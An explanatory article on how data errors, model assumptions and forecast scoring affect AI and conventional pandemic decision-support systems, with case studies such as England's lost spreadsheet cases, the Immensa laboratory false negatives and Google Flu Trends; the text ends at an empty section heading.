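# Errors in AI Pandemic Advice: How They Reach Lockdown and Allocation Decisions, and How to Catch Them

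## How pandemic decision-support systems turn data into policy

A pandemic decision-support system is software that predicts the course of an epidemic or recommends a response to it and leaves the decision to officials. Governments relied on such systems during the COVID-19 pandemic when closing schools and businesses and when allocating hospital beds, vaccines and tests. Most were conventional epidemic models, which used equations for the spread of a virus or curves fitted to past counts. More recent uses of artificial intelligence include machine-learning programs that forecast hospital admissions and large language models that write analysis code, draft reports and, in experiments, propose restrictions.

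An error can enter anywhere between the first hospital report and the order that an official signs, and it rarely stays where it entered.

### One week, five stages

In an invented example, a region has 500 intensive care beds, and on Monday its hospitals report that patients occupy 350 of them. This is the data stage, and the count is already a little low because some hospitals report late. On Tuesday a model uses the counts to predict that patients will need about 495 beds by the following Monday if occupancy keeps doubling every 14 days (350 × 2^(7/14)). On Wednesday analysts use the prediction to recommend a policy, such as closing indoor restaurants from Friday. On Thursday officials decide whether to accept, soften, postpone or refuse the advice. The outcome, in infections, deaths and lost income, emerges over the following weeks.

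The outcome then becomes data. Most patients who enter intensive care on the second Monday caught the virus well before the restaurants closed, so the count will be near 495 whether or not the closure works, and someone who reads the chart too soon will think it failed. Some weeks later, the opposite mistake can occur. The closure flattens the counts, but a model with no record of it treats the flattening as the natural course of the epidemic, predicts low numbers and so supports reopening too early. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, call such dynamics "policy-endogenous", meaning that the curve a model learns from is partly the product of earlier interventions.

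Decisions also change what gets counted. From 13 March 2020, the United Kingdom told people with symptoms to isolate at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. Counts of confirmed cases before and after that date therefore measured different things, even though they had the same label.

California used conventional models to inform its pandemic restrictions. *CalCAT* (Linton and León, 2026) describes a tool that the state's public health department launched in June 2020. It gathers publicly available models of California, combines them into an ensemble, and displays estimates of current transmission, forecasts of hospital admissions and occupied beds, and longer-range scenarios. Staff condensed this output into weekly updates for the state's leaders. Projections of intensive care capacity supported the regional stay-at-home order of winter 2020–21, and the tool also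 informed the county risk tiers that governed, among other things, how full a business could be. Linton and León work for the department that runs the tool, and they do not examine whether the projections were accurate or whether the leaders would have acted the same way without them.

### The SEIR model and the reproduction number

The prediction stage very often rests on the susceptible-exposed-infectious-recovered model, or SEIR. It sorts a population of N people into four groups. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on. Infectious people (I) can, and recovered people (Rec) no longer can and are immune. Four equations give the daily flow between the groups:

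- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − σE
- dI/dt = σE − γI
- dRec/dt = γI

The parameter β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The average person spends 1/σ days in the exposed group and 1/γ days in the infectious group. The product SI in the first two equations makes epidemics hard to judge by intuition. New infections depend on how many people are already infectious, so growth in infections causes further growth until susceptible people run short.

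The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. At the start of an outbreak, with no controls and nobody immune, it is called R0, and in this model R0 = β/γ. If one infectious person infects 0.6 people a day for five days, R0 is 3. Later R falls to R0 × S/N. Infections grow while R is above 1 and shrink while it is below 1.

With an R0 of 3, R falls to 1 if two thirds of the population becomes immune, or if people meet less and cut the transmission rate β by two thirds. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, point out that meeting less leaves as many people at risk as before, which is why COVID-19 models of very different design agreed that the disease could surge again when societies reopened.

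A lockdown therefore appears in an SEIR model as a smaller β. The modeller must assume or estimate the size of the reduction. Holmdahl and Buckee list contact rates among the three parameters that most limited COVID-19 prediction, and note that modellers often took them from diary studies done in other countries at other times. An error in β alone can make a projection badly wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

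### Doubling time and the delay to hospital

R determines how far transmission must fall, but the timing of a lockdown depends more on how fast the epidemic is growing, which R does not measure. If infections grow at a rate r per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r days. Early in an SEIR epidemic, r and R0 are related by R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ).

Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.25 per day, a doubling time of 2.8 days. If people are exposed for two days and infectious for three, R0 is 1.5 × 1.75, or about 2.6. If they are exposed for three days and infectious for five, it is 1.75 × 2.25, or about 3.9. The same case counts give both values because the assumed durations differ, and in the first months of a new disease nobody knows those durations well. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, did a fuller version of this calculation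 and got R0 values from 2 to 5 for the same growth rate. Different growth rates can also give the same R0. An early study had estimated an R0 of 2.2 from a 7.4-day doubling time, and Pellis and colleagues showed that an epidemic doubling every 3.5 days could have the same R0.

Their own estimate, from confirmed cases across Europe before strong restrictions, was an average doubling time of just under three days, with countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3. The first published figures, from China, had been six to seven days. Confirmed cases are a poor measure of how many people have the virus, but they still give the right doubling time if a country misses a constant share of its infections, because the growth rate is unchanged. Italian hospital and intensive care figures, which depend much less on testing policy, grew at similar rates, which supports the estimate.

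A lockdown reduces hospital admissions only after a delay. People who catch COVID-19 develop symptoms after about five days on average, and those who need hospital care are admitted an average of 5.1 days later in the British records that Pellis and colleagues analysed, and 2.6 days later in Singapore. Outside Singapore, the two averages always added up to at least nine days. If cases double every three days, they grow eightfold in that time. A hospital that admits 20 COVID-19 patients a day could therefore expect roughly 160 a day by the time a lockdown began to reduce admissions, even if the lockdown stopped all transmission immediately. Daily confirmed cases in Britain followed this pattern. They kept growing at the same exponential rate for about nine days after the government advised people with symptoms to isolate, and rose about eightfold.

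Getting data sooner can make pandemic policy much more effective, at least in simulation. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models policy as a control loop, in which a fixed rule tightens or loosens restrictions according to the latest measured burden. When the data came from hospital tests with a 14-day lag, the rule had to react gently. With rapid public testing and a two-day lag, it could react about two and a half times as strongly, and the simulated epidemic produced 80% fewer cases with slightly lighter restrictions on average. Real governments do not adjust restrictions as smoothly as a control rule does, so the 80% figure is better evidence that faster data helps than of how much it helps. Still, the result suggests that an agency with money for one improvement should compare the benefits of faster data and a better model before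 buying the model.

### Four kinds of system

People use "the model" to refer to several kinds of software that do quite different jobs. The kinds differ in their output. The table uses the earlier example of an invented region with 500 beds.

| Kind of system | What it might output on Tuesday | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model | Peak of 900 patients if nothing changes, 450 if restaurants close | The description of transmission and the assumed effect of closing |
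| Statistical or machine-learning forecaster | 490 patients next Monday, with a 95% prediction interval of 430 to 560 | The resemblance between past and future |
| Optimiser or reinforcement learner | Close restaurants on Friday, keep schools open | The simulator it searched in and the goal it pursued |
| Language-model agent | A written proposal to close restaurants, with reasons | All of the above that it draws on, plus its reading of the situation |

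SEIR is the standard mechanistic model. Statistical forecasters instead extend a pattern without modelling the mechanism behind it. The original COVID-19 model of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, took the shape of the epidemic curve from outbreaks in China and Italy and applied it elsewhere. Holmdahl and Buckee consider purely statistical methods generally unsuited to predicting a peak months away or the effect of an intervention, but these methods can do very well over a few weeks. Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University told KJZZ (*This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective*, 2026) that a competition-winning model of this season's viruses relies on three regularities: a seasonal virus returns at about the same time each year, neighbouring states resemble each other, and big or small years tend to be shared across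 states. A governor could not use these regularities to predict the effect of closing schools.

Optimisers recommend an action directly, by searching for the one that scores best on a stated objective. A reinforcement learner does this by trial and error over many simulated epidemics. Someone must first write the objective, which means deciding how many days of closed schools count as much as one death. That is a political judgement, and once it is built into the software, an official can approve the result without noticing that anyone made that judgement. According to Memon and colleagues, policies trained this way also transfer poorly from one disease or period to another.

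A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads the situation and proposes actions. In EpiWorld, the system Memon and colleagues built, the agent receives the current figures and public-health rules that limit what it may propose. A second program, trained on past epidemics, predicts what each proposal would lead to, and the agent revises. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) presents another combination, EPIAGENT, in which a language model draws a diagram of the groups and flows in an epidemic and then turns it into simulator code. The diagram is partly meant to make the epidemic model easier to verify.

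### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is a statement of what is expected to happen, and anyone can score it against the outcome. A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen under given assumptions, such as no lockdown. The "900 if nothing changes" in the table is a projection. If officials close the restaurants and the peak comes to 450, that result doesn't show whether the 900 was right or wrong, because the projection assumed no change.

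The model by Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London, which guided policy in Britain and the United States in 2020, was conditional in this way. It projected how many people might die over two years under various distancing measures. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* distinguishes six purposes for a set of scenarios, including choosing between interventions, testing how sensitive a result is to an assumption, and scanning for distant threats. A set designed for one purpose can mislead a reader who uses it for another, such as someone who treats a worst case built for contingency planning as an estimate of what will happen next month.

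The distinction is less clear in practice, because every forecast that extends more than a week or two depends on an unstated assumption about policy. A four-week forecast made in the middle of a surge is based on the assumption either that officials will act or that they won't. Whoever commissions a forecast should ask which assumption was used.

### Who uses AI for this work in 2026

Machine-learning forecasting is operational, and epidemiologists routinely use language models for coding. AI systems that choose restrictions are still at the research stage.

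The Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes short-term ensemble forecasts of hospital admissions and emergency visits, seasonal scenarios, and assessments of outbreaks such as Ebola and measles. Health departments use its tools; ASTHO, the association of US state health officials, cites measles modelling in South Carolina. The federal inventory of AI uses lists the centre's disease modelling at the "Implementation and Assessment" stage (HHS, *Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics Disease Modeling*). The entry describes "a set of models" without separating machine learning from conventional equations, so it is weak evidence of how much AI is involved. *The CDC placed early bets on AI* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) counted 54 deployed uses of AI or machine learning across the CDC, and the same caution applies to that figure.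 The agency now has an AI strategy running to 2030. Outside teams such as Fox's submit live flu forecasts every week, and *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that a Google model took first place in the CDC's comparison.

Language models have entered this work less visibly. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, Smith, Girin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the fellows of three advanced field epidemiology programmes in Canada, the United States and Europe, trainees who spend most of their time working in public health agencies. Of 220 fellows, 105 answered, and 69 of those (66%) used AI in their work. Among the users, 91% used it to troubleshoot code, 75% to write code, and 28% to suggest methods of analysis. Only 20% of all respondents had received any training in AI, and 42% did not know whether their institution had a policy on it.

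Fellows who use AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. If none of the 115 who didn't respond used it, the true share would still be 31%. The survey dates from late 2024, and the tools have improved greatly since then. The coding figures matter most for anyone auditing a decision-support system. A script that a chatbot wrote to clean hospital counts is part of the data stage, which comes before all the others, and an agency's list of AI systems may well not include it.

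Some systems are still being developed and tested. Researchers at ITMO University in St Petersburg have built a prototype in which mathematical models calculate the course of flu and other respiratory infections, AI agents write the report, and each statement is checked against the calculations. An influenza research institute has tested parts of it, according to CNews' *В ИТМО разработали ИИ-систему для оперативного мониторинга заболеваемости гриппом и ОРВИ* (2026). In *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes its work on AI summaries of outbreak reports as exploratory and calls human oversight essential before such tools are used in real surveillance.

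The most ambitious attempt to automate model building came from the US military. In September 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) picked the teams for its programme Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling, or ASKEM (DARPA, 2022). DARPA argued in *ASKEM* that modellers lose track of the inputs, assumptions and choices behind a model, so the next team cannot tell why the model behaves as it does. Epidemics such as COVID-19 were a main test case for the programme.

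The programme's workbench, Terarium, covers most of the route from data to recommendation. According to DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, a user uploads a scientific paper, and the software extracts the model, its parameter values and the interventions it considers. The user can then add groups or regions, with an AI assistant writing the code, fit the result to local data, run simulations, and have the software optimise an intervention policy. A separate component checks outputs for mistakes and physically impossible predictions. This improves traceability, but it also means that a parameter the software misreads from a PDF can reach an optimised policy without anyone having typed it in. A wrong but plausible value would pass a test for impossible ones.

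Uncharted Software built Terarium under a $19.3 million contract expected to end in January 2026, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project*. The company has since evaluated its own workbench for epidemic modelling in *Integrating Human Expertise and AI Capabilities*. Neither Uncharted Software nor DARPA names a health agency that has based a decision on the result.

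## Checking the data before a model uses them

Most errors in epidemic data are accidental, such as a hospital reporting late or a file losing some of its rows. A forecasting model cannot distinguish these errors from real changes in the epidemic, so someone has to look for them before the model runs. The checks below are designed to catch accidental errors, and a person who falsifies records can get past many of them.

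### Late reports

Suppose a region's complete count of hospital admissions for yesterday is 1,000, and today's count so far is 700, which is 30% lower. The first-day count in this region usually includes only 60% of the eventual total, so the best estimate for today is 700 / 0.6, or about 1,167, a rise of 17%. If both trends continued, the raw counts would halve about every two days, while the corrected counts would double about every four and a half days.

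An analyst would normally use more than two days of data and compare Mondays with Mondays, because hospitals do less paperwork at weekends. The analyst would still need to correct the figures for the latest few days.

The correction, often called nowcasting, requires the agency to save a copy of its data every day. After some weeks, the agency can compare the counts it had for each date after one, two and three days with the final total. This gives the typical share reported by each point, perhaps 60%, 85% and 95%. It then divides each recent count by the matching share. More elaborate versions let the shares vary by weekday and by hospital, and they give a range. If the first-day share has varied between 50% and 75%, today's total lies somewhere between 933 and 1,400, which could be anything from a 7% fall to a 40% rise. Officials should see that range because it shows that the total may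 have fallen or risen.

All of this assumes that reports arrive as fast as they used to. The table shows what today's 700 would mean if they now arrive more slowly, although the correction gives 1,167 in every row.

| Share of today's patients already reported | True total | True change since yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,556 | +56% |
| 60% | 1,167 | +17% |
| 70% | 1,000 | none |
| 80% | 875 | −12.5% |

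The first row shows the dangerous case, because overwhelmed hospitals tend to report more slowly, so the correction is likely to be too small when the epidemic is growing fastest. The last row could result from a new electronic reporting system that speeds up reporting, which would make the correction show a rise that never happened. An analyst can catch either problem a day later. If the usual pattern holds, today's count should grow to about 990 by tomorrow (85% of 1,167). If it reaches only 860, reporting has probably sped up and the correction was too large.

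Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group forecasts flu and COVID-19 admissions for US states. Its *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) describes first hospital counts as incomplete and some later revisions as "massive", with Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri among the worst states for both diseases. To see how much perfect correction would help, the group gave one of its flu models the final figures, which nobody had at the time. That model generally beat every other model by a good margin. Most of the others were more complicated than a delay correction, so an agency may gain more from fixing its recent counts than from buying another model.

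The same result should concern anyone who buys a forecasting system, because a vendor who tests a model on final data gives it information that no user will have when forecasting. The test should use archived copies of the data as they stood on each forecast date.

### England's missing 16,000 cases

Delay correction works only for records that eventually arrive. According to Fetzer and Graeber's *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, 15,841 positive COVID-19 cases in England, around 15 to 20% of the total, failed to reach contact tracers between 25 September and 2 October 2020. The case records passed through an Excel spreadsheet, which cut off everything beyond its maximum number of rows. The infected people still received their results and the usual advice to isolate, but the tracers were late in calling the people they had been near to ask them to isolate too.

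The cases were also missing from the published daily totals until officials added them over a single weekend. A model that used those totals by publication date would have shown a week of slower growth followed by a sharp jump.

Staff can detect this fault with little effort by comparing, every day, the number of records the laboratory system sends with the number the tracing system receives. File length can also reveal missing records. The older Excel format holds at most 65,536 rows, so a file that ends on exactly that row has probably lost some.

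The harm is harder to establish. In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), the economists Fetzer and Graeber treated the fault as a natural experiment, meaning an accident that assigns people or places to different conditions much as a researcher would at random. Some areas lost more cases than others for reasons that apparently had little to do with their epidemics, so the economists could compare what happened next in each. They attributed more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths to the late tracing, and called the estimates conservative.

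Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, followed individuals instead of areas. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days, all from community testing sites. Tracing finished six days after the test in the delayed group and three days after it in the comparison group. Any damage should appear mainly among contacts of contacts, because direct contacts had usually met the infected person before the fault could make a difference. Among contacts of contacts outside the household, 7.9% became cases in the delayed group, against 5.9% in the comparison group. Most contacts lived in the same household, however, and the rates across all contacts of contacts were almost identical (5.8% and 5.7%). Hospital admission rates were also almost identical (3.4% and 3.2%). Deaths were too rare to compare.

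These results are difficult to reconcile. An extra 125,000 infections would be about eight for every delayed case, whereas the individual data show an excess of roughly 90 cases in total among named contacts outside the household. The individual study must miss some of the harm, because each of those cases could have started a longer chain and people can't name a stranger they infected on a bus. But the regional study also has a serious problem. According to Findlater and colleagues, it counted cases with test dates from 20 to 27 September as the affected ones, which only approximates the records that went missing, and infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others at the time.

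Several of Findlater's colleagues work for the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over England's testing and tracing and would benefit from a low estimate of the harm. Even so, their study design more directly captures how a tracing failure causes harm, and the true number of extra infections was probably well below 125,000. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a review of British pandemic measures, found only one natural experiment on a tracing failure. The review rated that study as high quality but still judged the overall evidence on contact tracing inconclusive.

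### False negatives from the Immensa laboratory

A year later, every record arrived but thousands contained the wrong result, so comparing record counts would not have caught the error. According to the Royal College of Pathologists' (2022) summary of the official findings, staff at a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, run by Immensa Health Clinic, had incorrectly set the threshold that separates a positive PCR test from a negative one. From 2 September to 12 October 2021, the laboratory reported about 39,000 results as negative that should have been positive. Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab* reports that the errors affected around 10% of the laboratory's samples, but 0.3% of all samples in the national testing programme.

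An error of 0.3% is too small to see on a national chart, but it can be very large in places that send their samples to one laboratory. In this case, the South West of England stood out. A model that predicted the region's hospital demand from its confirmed cases would have predicted too few patients. People with false negative results also carried on meeting others, which increased the actual number of patients.

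A second kind of test exposed the fault. Many people took a rapid lateral flow test at home and, if it was positive, had a PCR test to confirm it. Some disagreement between the two is normal. *Study-design in pandemics* reports that a PCR test contradicted 8.3% of positive home tests in the week to 1 September. Over the next five weeks, the share was 9.7%, 12.6%, 11.5%, 15.4% and, in the week to 6 October, 17.7%. After the authorities suspended the laboratory, the share fell to 7.4%. Members of the public, particularly in the South West, noticed the unusual run of negative PCR results and alerted journalists.

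With almost 30,000 matched pairs of tests a week, chance moves this percentage by only a few tenths of a point. The 12.6% for the week to 15 September was therefore a clear signal, about four weeks before the errors stopped. False positives make up a larger share of positive home tests when few people are infected, but random surveys showed that infection was common, so this could not explain the figure. The obvious next step was to break the percentage down by laboratory.

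Such surveys are valuable because they don't depend on who comes forward for a test, but they can be slow. In the survey behind *Breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infections in double and triple vaccinated adults*, prevalence in the South West was 1.97% in the later autumn round, the highest of any English region, but only 0.59% in the round before. A regional comparison with that earlier round would therefore not have revealed a problem. The false negatives may have contributed to the rise.

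In *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 results*, Smith, Loman and colleagues estimated the harm by first calculating how many cases the laboratory would have reported if its sensitivity had not dropped, then comparing the most affected local areas with comparator populations. ITV's *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections* (2022) reported that the health agency estimated about 55,000 additional infections, 680 additional hospital admissions and just over 20 additional deaths in the most affected areas.

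*Immensa Covid scandal investigation finally published*, by the campaign group Good Law Project, which had taken the government to court over the affair, cites a much higher estimate by the epidemiologist Deepti Gurdasani of up to 200,000 infections and more than 1,000 deaths. The two estimates differ less than fourfold on infections but about fiftyfold on deaths. The agency's figures imply about one death per 2,750 infections and Gurdasani's about one per 200, so the main disagreement is over how deadly an infection was in a largely vaccinated population. The agency's death estimate covers only the worst-hit areas and is probably too low as a national total. Its infection estimate is better supported because it comes from an explicit comparison between areas.

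The official investigation concluded that the testing programme could not have prevented the laboratory's mistake but could have found it sooner. UKHSA (2022) says it has since changed its systems to find such mistakes sooner.

### Changed definitions and repeated people

Data can also mislead when every record is correct, as they did after Britain limited testing to hospital patients in March 2020. If those patients had made up a fifth of confirmed cases until then, the change alone would have cut the count by 80%, and a model fitted to the counts would have shown a collapse in transmission. No statistical test reliably distinguishes a break like this from a real change in transmission. The agency therefore needs to keep a dated log of every change in who is tested and what counts as a case, and the modellers need to read it.

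Old data can also be unsuitable. The Delphi forecasters left out two pandemic winters because flu had almost disappeared. That left them effectively two seasons to learn from, and the next season was the worst in 15 years.

Counting the same person more than once causes a less visible error. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* reported a large series of surveys on whether people followed the isolation rules. According to a 2022 correction, some respondents had answered more than once, but wrongly assigned identity numbers had hidden the repeats. The main findings held in a new analysis, but repeats can make a survey look more precise than it is. If 1,000 answers come from 500 people who each answer the same way twice, the margin of error should be about 1.4 times as wide as it would be for 1,000 different people. Duplicates distort case counts more directly, because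 each one adds an infection to the total.

An analyst finds duplicates by matching records on several identifiers. Findlater and colleagues matched on health service number, name, date of birth and postcode in repeated rounds, and kept the earliest positive test when a person had several.

### Search data and Google Flu Trends

A proxy is something easy to measure that usually rises and falls with the thing you want to know. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches as a proxy for flu. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's past figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that followed those figures best. The CDC's figures took a week or two to appear, while search data was available within about a day.

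The selection method was weak because, with 50 million candidate terms and only a few years of flu data, many terms will match the data by coincidence or because they share a season with flu. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. A model that has partly learned to detect winter will miss flu that comes at another time. In 2009, this model badly underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which began in spring.

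After Google revised the model, it overestimated flu instead of underestimating it. At the height of the 2012–13 season, it estimated about twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC recorded. *The Parable of Google Flu Trends* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. One likely cause was alarming news coverage, which prompts healthy people to search for flu. The paper also pointed to changes in Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related terms and offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes would have produced more flu searches without any more flu. This is hard to prove from outside because Google never published the full list of search terms the model used. The company stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

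Anyone could have caught the problem early by subtracting each official figure, once it arrived, from the estimate for the same week. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and each week were independent, ten overestimates in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. Real errors persist from week to week, which makes such runs more likely, but a run of several months leaves little doubt that the estimates are biased upward.

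Forecasters learned to use proxies alongside official counts and to keep recalibrating the proxies. Lazer and colleagues showed that three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu better than Google Flu Trends did, and that combining the two was better still. Forecasters still use search data this way. Shemetov and Weber tested adding Google's symptom searches, wastewater measurements and emergency department visits to their model of hospital admissions. The visits improved the forecasts most, which makes sense because a visit to an emergency department is much closer to a hospital admission than a search is.

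### Language models that read outbreak reports

The first report of an outbreak often appears in a local newspaper or a health worker's notebook. Large language models can turn such text into a table of diseases, places, dates and case counts. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues used a small model to do this for more than 85,000 news articles from 28 European countries, because official tracking of animal outbreaks typically lags their onset by about two weeks. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, response teams digitised community health workers' notes and analysed them with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, a World Health Organization official said that a situation report now takes an hour instead of a day.

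The European Commission's Joint Research Centre likewise reported in August 2026 that AI could gather scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. In July 2026, its *The Digital Health Perspectives* had described giving the same text to several models and combining their answers, partly because any one model can invent facts. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), by researchers at the Centre, scores models separately on disease name, country, date and number of confirmed cases. This is sensible because a single average would not show that a model always gets the country right but often gets the number of cases wrong.

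Error rates vary widely between comparable tasks. Two standard measures are precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of real items that the system found. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested an automated system, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, that listed the outbreaks described in scientific papers. For Lassa fever, precision was 0.83 and recall was 1.00. For Zika, they were 0.49 and 0.45. At the Zika rates, if the papers described 100 real outbreaks, the system would find 45 of them and add about 47 wrong entries. The total of about 92 would be close to the true count, so the errors would only show up if someone checked the individual entries.

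Language models are particularly weak at extracting numerical results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which used trials of sepsis treatments, the best model of mid-2024 got one in five outcome entries wrong.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial in Japan in which five reviewers extracted information from mpox papers with or without a language model. Accuracy was 100%. The model saved about eight minutes per task, but with only 20 tasks, that saving could have been due to chance. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, replied that the fields contained no quantitative data and that a reader could have filled them in from the abstract. Epidemic models need case numbers, so the accuracy result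 may not apply to extracting data for them.

Most of these tests used models older or smaller than the best available in late 2026, so current error rates may well be lower. An agency should measure its own error rate by having staff check randomly chosen entries against the original reports. If they check 200 entries and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5% (three divided by the number checked).

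A second model can do some of that checking, but it may miss errors when it reviews data that has already been extracted. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to review it. The model approved nine of ten false publication dates and all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped between columns or rows, sometimes citing a page number as proof. It works better to have two models read the source independently and then compare their answers. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a test in which a single model was right about 80% of the time, while answers on which two models agreed were right 94% of the time. The comparison is useful for deciding where people should look first, but 6% of the answers on which both models agreed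 were still wrong.

People can also ring the local health office to learn what they could not learn by rereading a report. BEACON, an outbreak-reporting service at Boston University, uses AI to find possible outbreaks in local media, and trained analysts verify each one before the service releases it. Boston 25 News (2026) reports that the analysts work in 13 countries and cover 21 languages, and that BEACON published reports of more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year. The news report does not give the number of signals the analysts rejected, which would show how much they add. Any agency with a similar arrangement should record that number.

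### A checklist for incoming data

Staff can do these checks in order whenever new data arrive, and software can later repeat most of them as automatic alarms.

1. Save an unaltered copy with the date and time.
2. Compare the number of records sent with the number received, for each source. Look for missing hospitals and for files that end at a technical limit.
3. Read the log of changes in testing rules and case definitions. Mark any break so that the model doesn't fit a trend across it.
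4. Match records on several identifiers and remove duplicates.
5. Break results down by laboratory and by area, and compare them with a measure that doesn't share the same source, such as a second test or a random survey.
6. Correct the most recent days for late reports and attach a range. Check yesterday's correction against what has arrived since.
7. Compare each proxy with the official figures for the latest period that has both, and look for errors that all go the same way.
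8. Check a random sample of machine-extracted entries against the original text, with extra attention to case numbers and dates.
9. If a check fails and nobody can explain why, hold the model run or send the forecast out with the fault stated on its first page.

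## Judging whether a forecast is accurate enough to act on

A model can forecast badly even with clean data. An agency needs to know how large the model's errors usually are and whether errors of that size would change the decision. Standard scores measure the size of the errors, but whether they matter depends on what officials plan to do with the forecast.

### Three ways to score a forecast

In the invented region with 500 intensive care beds, the model predicted 490 patients for next Monday, with a 95% prediction interval of 430 to 560. Suppose the actual number is 520.

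The absolute error is the distance between the central forecast and the outcome, here 30 beds. It is easy to explain, but it ignores the interval, so two forecasters with the same central forecast get the same score even if one was much less certain.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 95% intervals, about 95 should contain the outcome. Coverage is a good test of whether forecasters state their uncertainty accurately, but they can pass it with intervals too wide to be useful.

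The weighted interval score, or WIS, penalises both faults. The forecaster states several quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. The interval above supplies two of them, 430 at the 2.5% level and 560 at the 97.5% level, and the central forecast of 490 is the 50% quantile, or median. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, give the score for K quantiles as

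WIS = (1/K) × Σ 2 × (1{y < qₖ} − τₖ) × (qₖ − y)

Here y is the outcome, qₖ is a quantile and τₖ is its level. The term 1{y < qₖ} equals 1 if the outcome fell below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. With an outcome of 520, the three quantiles contribute:

- 430 at 2.5%: 2 × (0 − 0.025) × (430 − 520) = 4.5
- 490 at 50%: 2 × (0 − 0.5) × (490 − 520) = 30
- 560 at 97.5%: 2 × (1 − 0.975) × (560 − 520) = 2

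 The three terms add up to 36.5, and dividing by three gives a WIS of 12.2.

If a forecaster gives only a median, the formula reduces to the absolute error. The next table shows what the intervals add. All three forecasts have a median of 490, so they have the same absolute error for each outcome (2, 30 and 110 beds).

| 95% interval | WIS if 492 patients | WIS if 520 patients | WIS if 600 patients |
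|---|---|---|---|
| 480 to 500 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 103.7 |
| 430 to 560 | 2.8 | 12.2 | 65.5 |
| 200 to 900 | 12.3 | 21.7 | 48.3 |

The narrow forecast gets a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the wide one when it is right, but a much worse score when it is wrong. Over many forecasts, forecasters get the best average score by stating the quantiles they believe, which is why statisticians call the WIS a proper score.

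The scorer must also decide in advance which version of the data counts as the outcome, because hospitals keep revising their figures. Wolffram and colleagues used the figure available after four weeks of revisions.

### The no-change baseline

A WIS of 12.2 is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually a baseline that predicts no change from the latest count. In the invented region, the baseline would have predicted 350 patients, perhaps with an interval of 310 to 390. The outcome was 520, which gives the baseline a WIS of 144.7. Dividing the model's score by the baseline's gives a relative WIS of 0.08, and a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

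In a quiet week, occupancy might go from 350 to 355. A model that predicted 370, with an interval of 330 to 410, would score 6.3, while the same baseline would score 3.0. The hospital would have done better by copying last week's number, even though the model was off by only 15 beds. If forecasts aren't compared with a baseline, a vendor could test a system on quiet weeks and report impressive accuracy.

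Many real models fail this comparison. In FluSight, the CDC's annual comparison of flu forecasts, only six of 23 models beat the baseline overall in the 2021–22 season (Mathis et al., 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). Two seasons later, the baseline still beat nine of the 28 models (CDC, *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*).

The CDC calculates these scores on the logarithms of the counts, so that large states don't dominate the average. On that scale, predicting 49 patients when 52 arrive is about as bad as predicting 490 when 520 arrive. But a planner who has to find the missing beds may care more about the second error, which is short by 30 beds instead of 3. The model with the best score may therefore not be the best one for that planner, who would need a score based on the harm a wrong allocation causes.

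### Google's AI-written flu model

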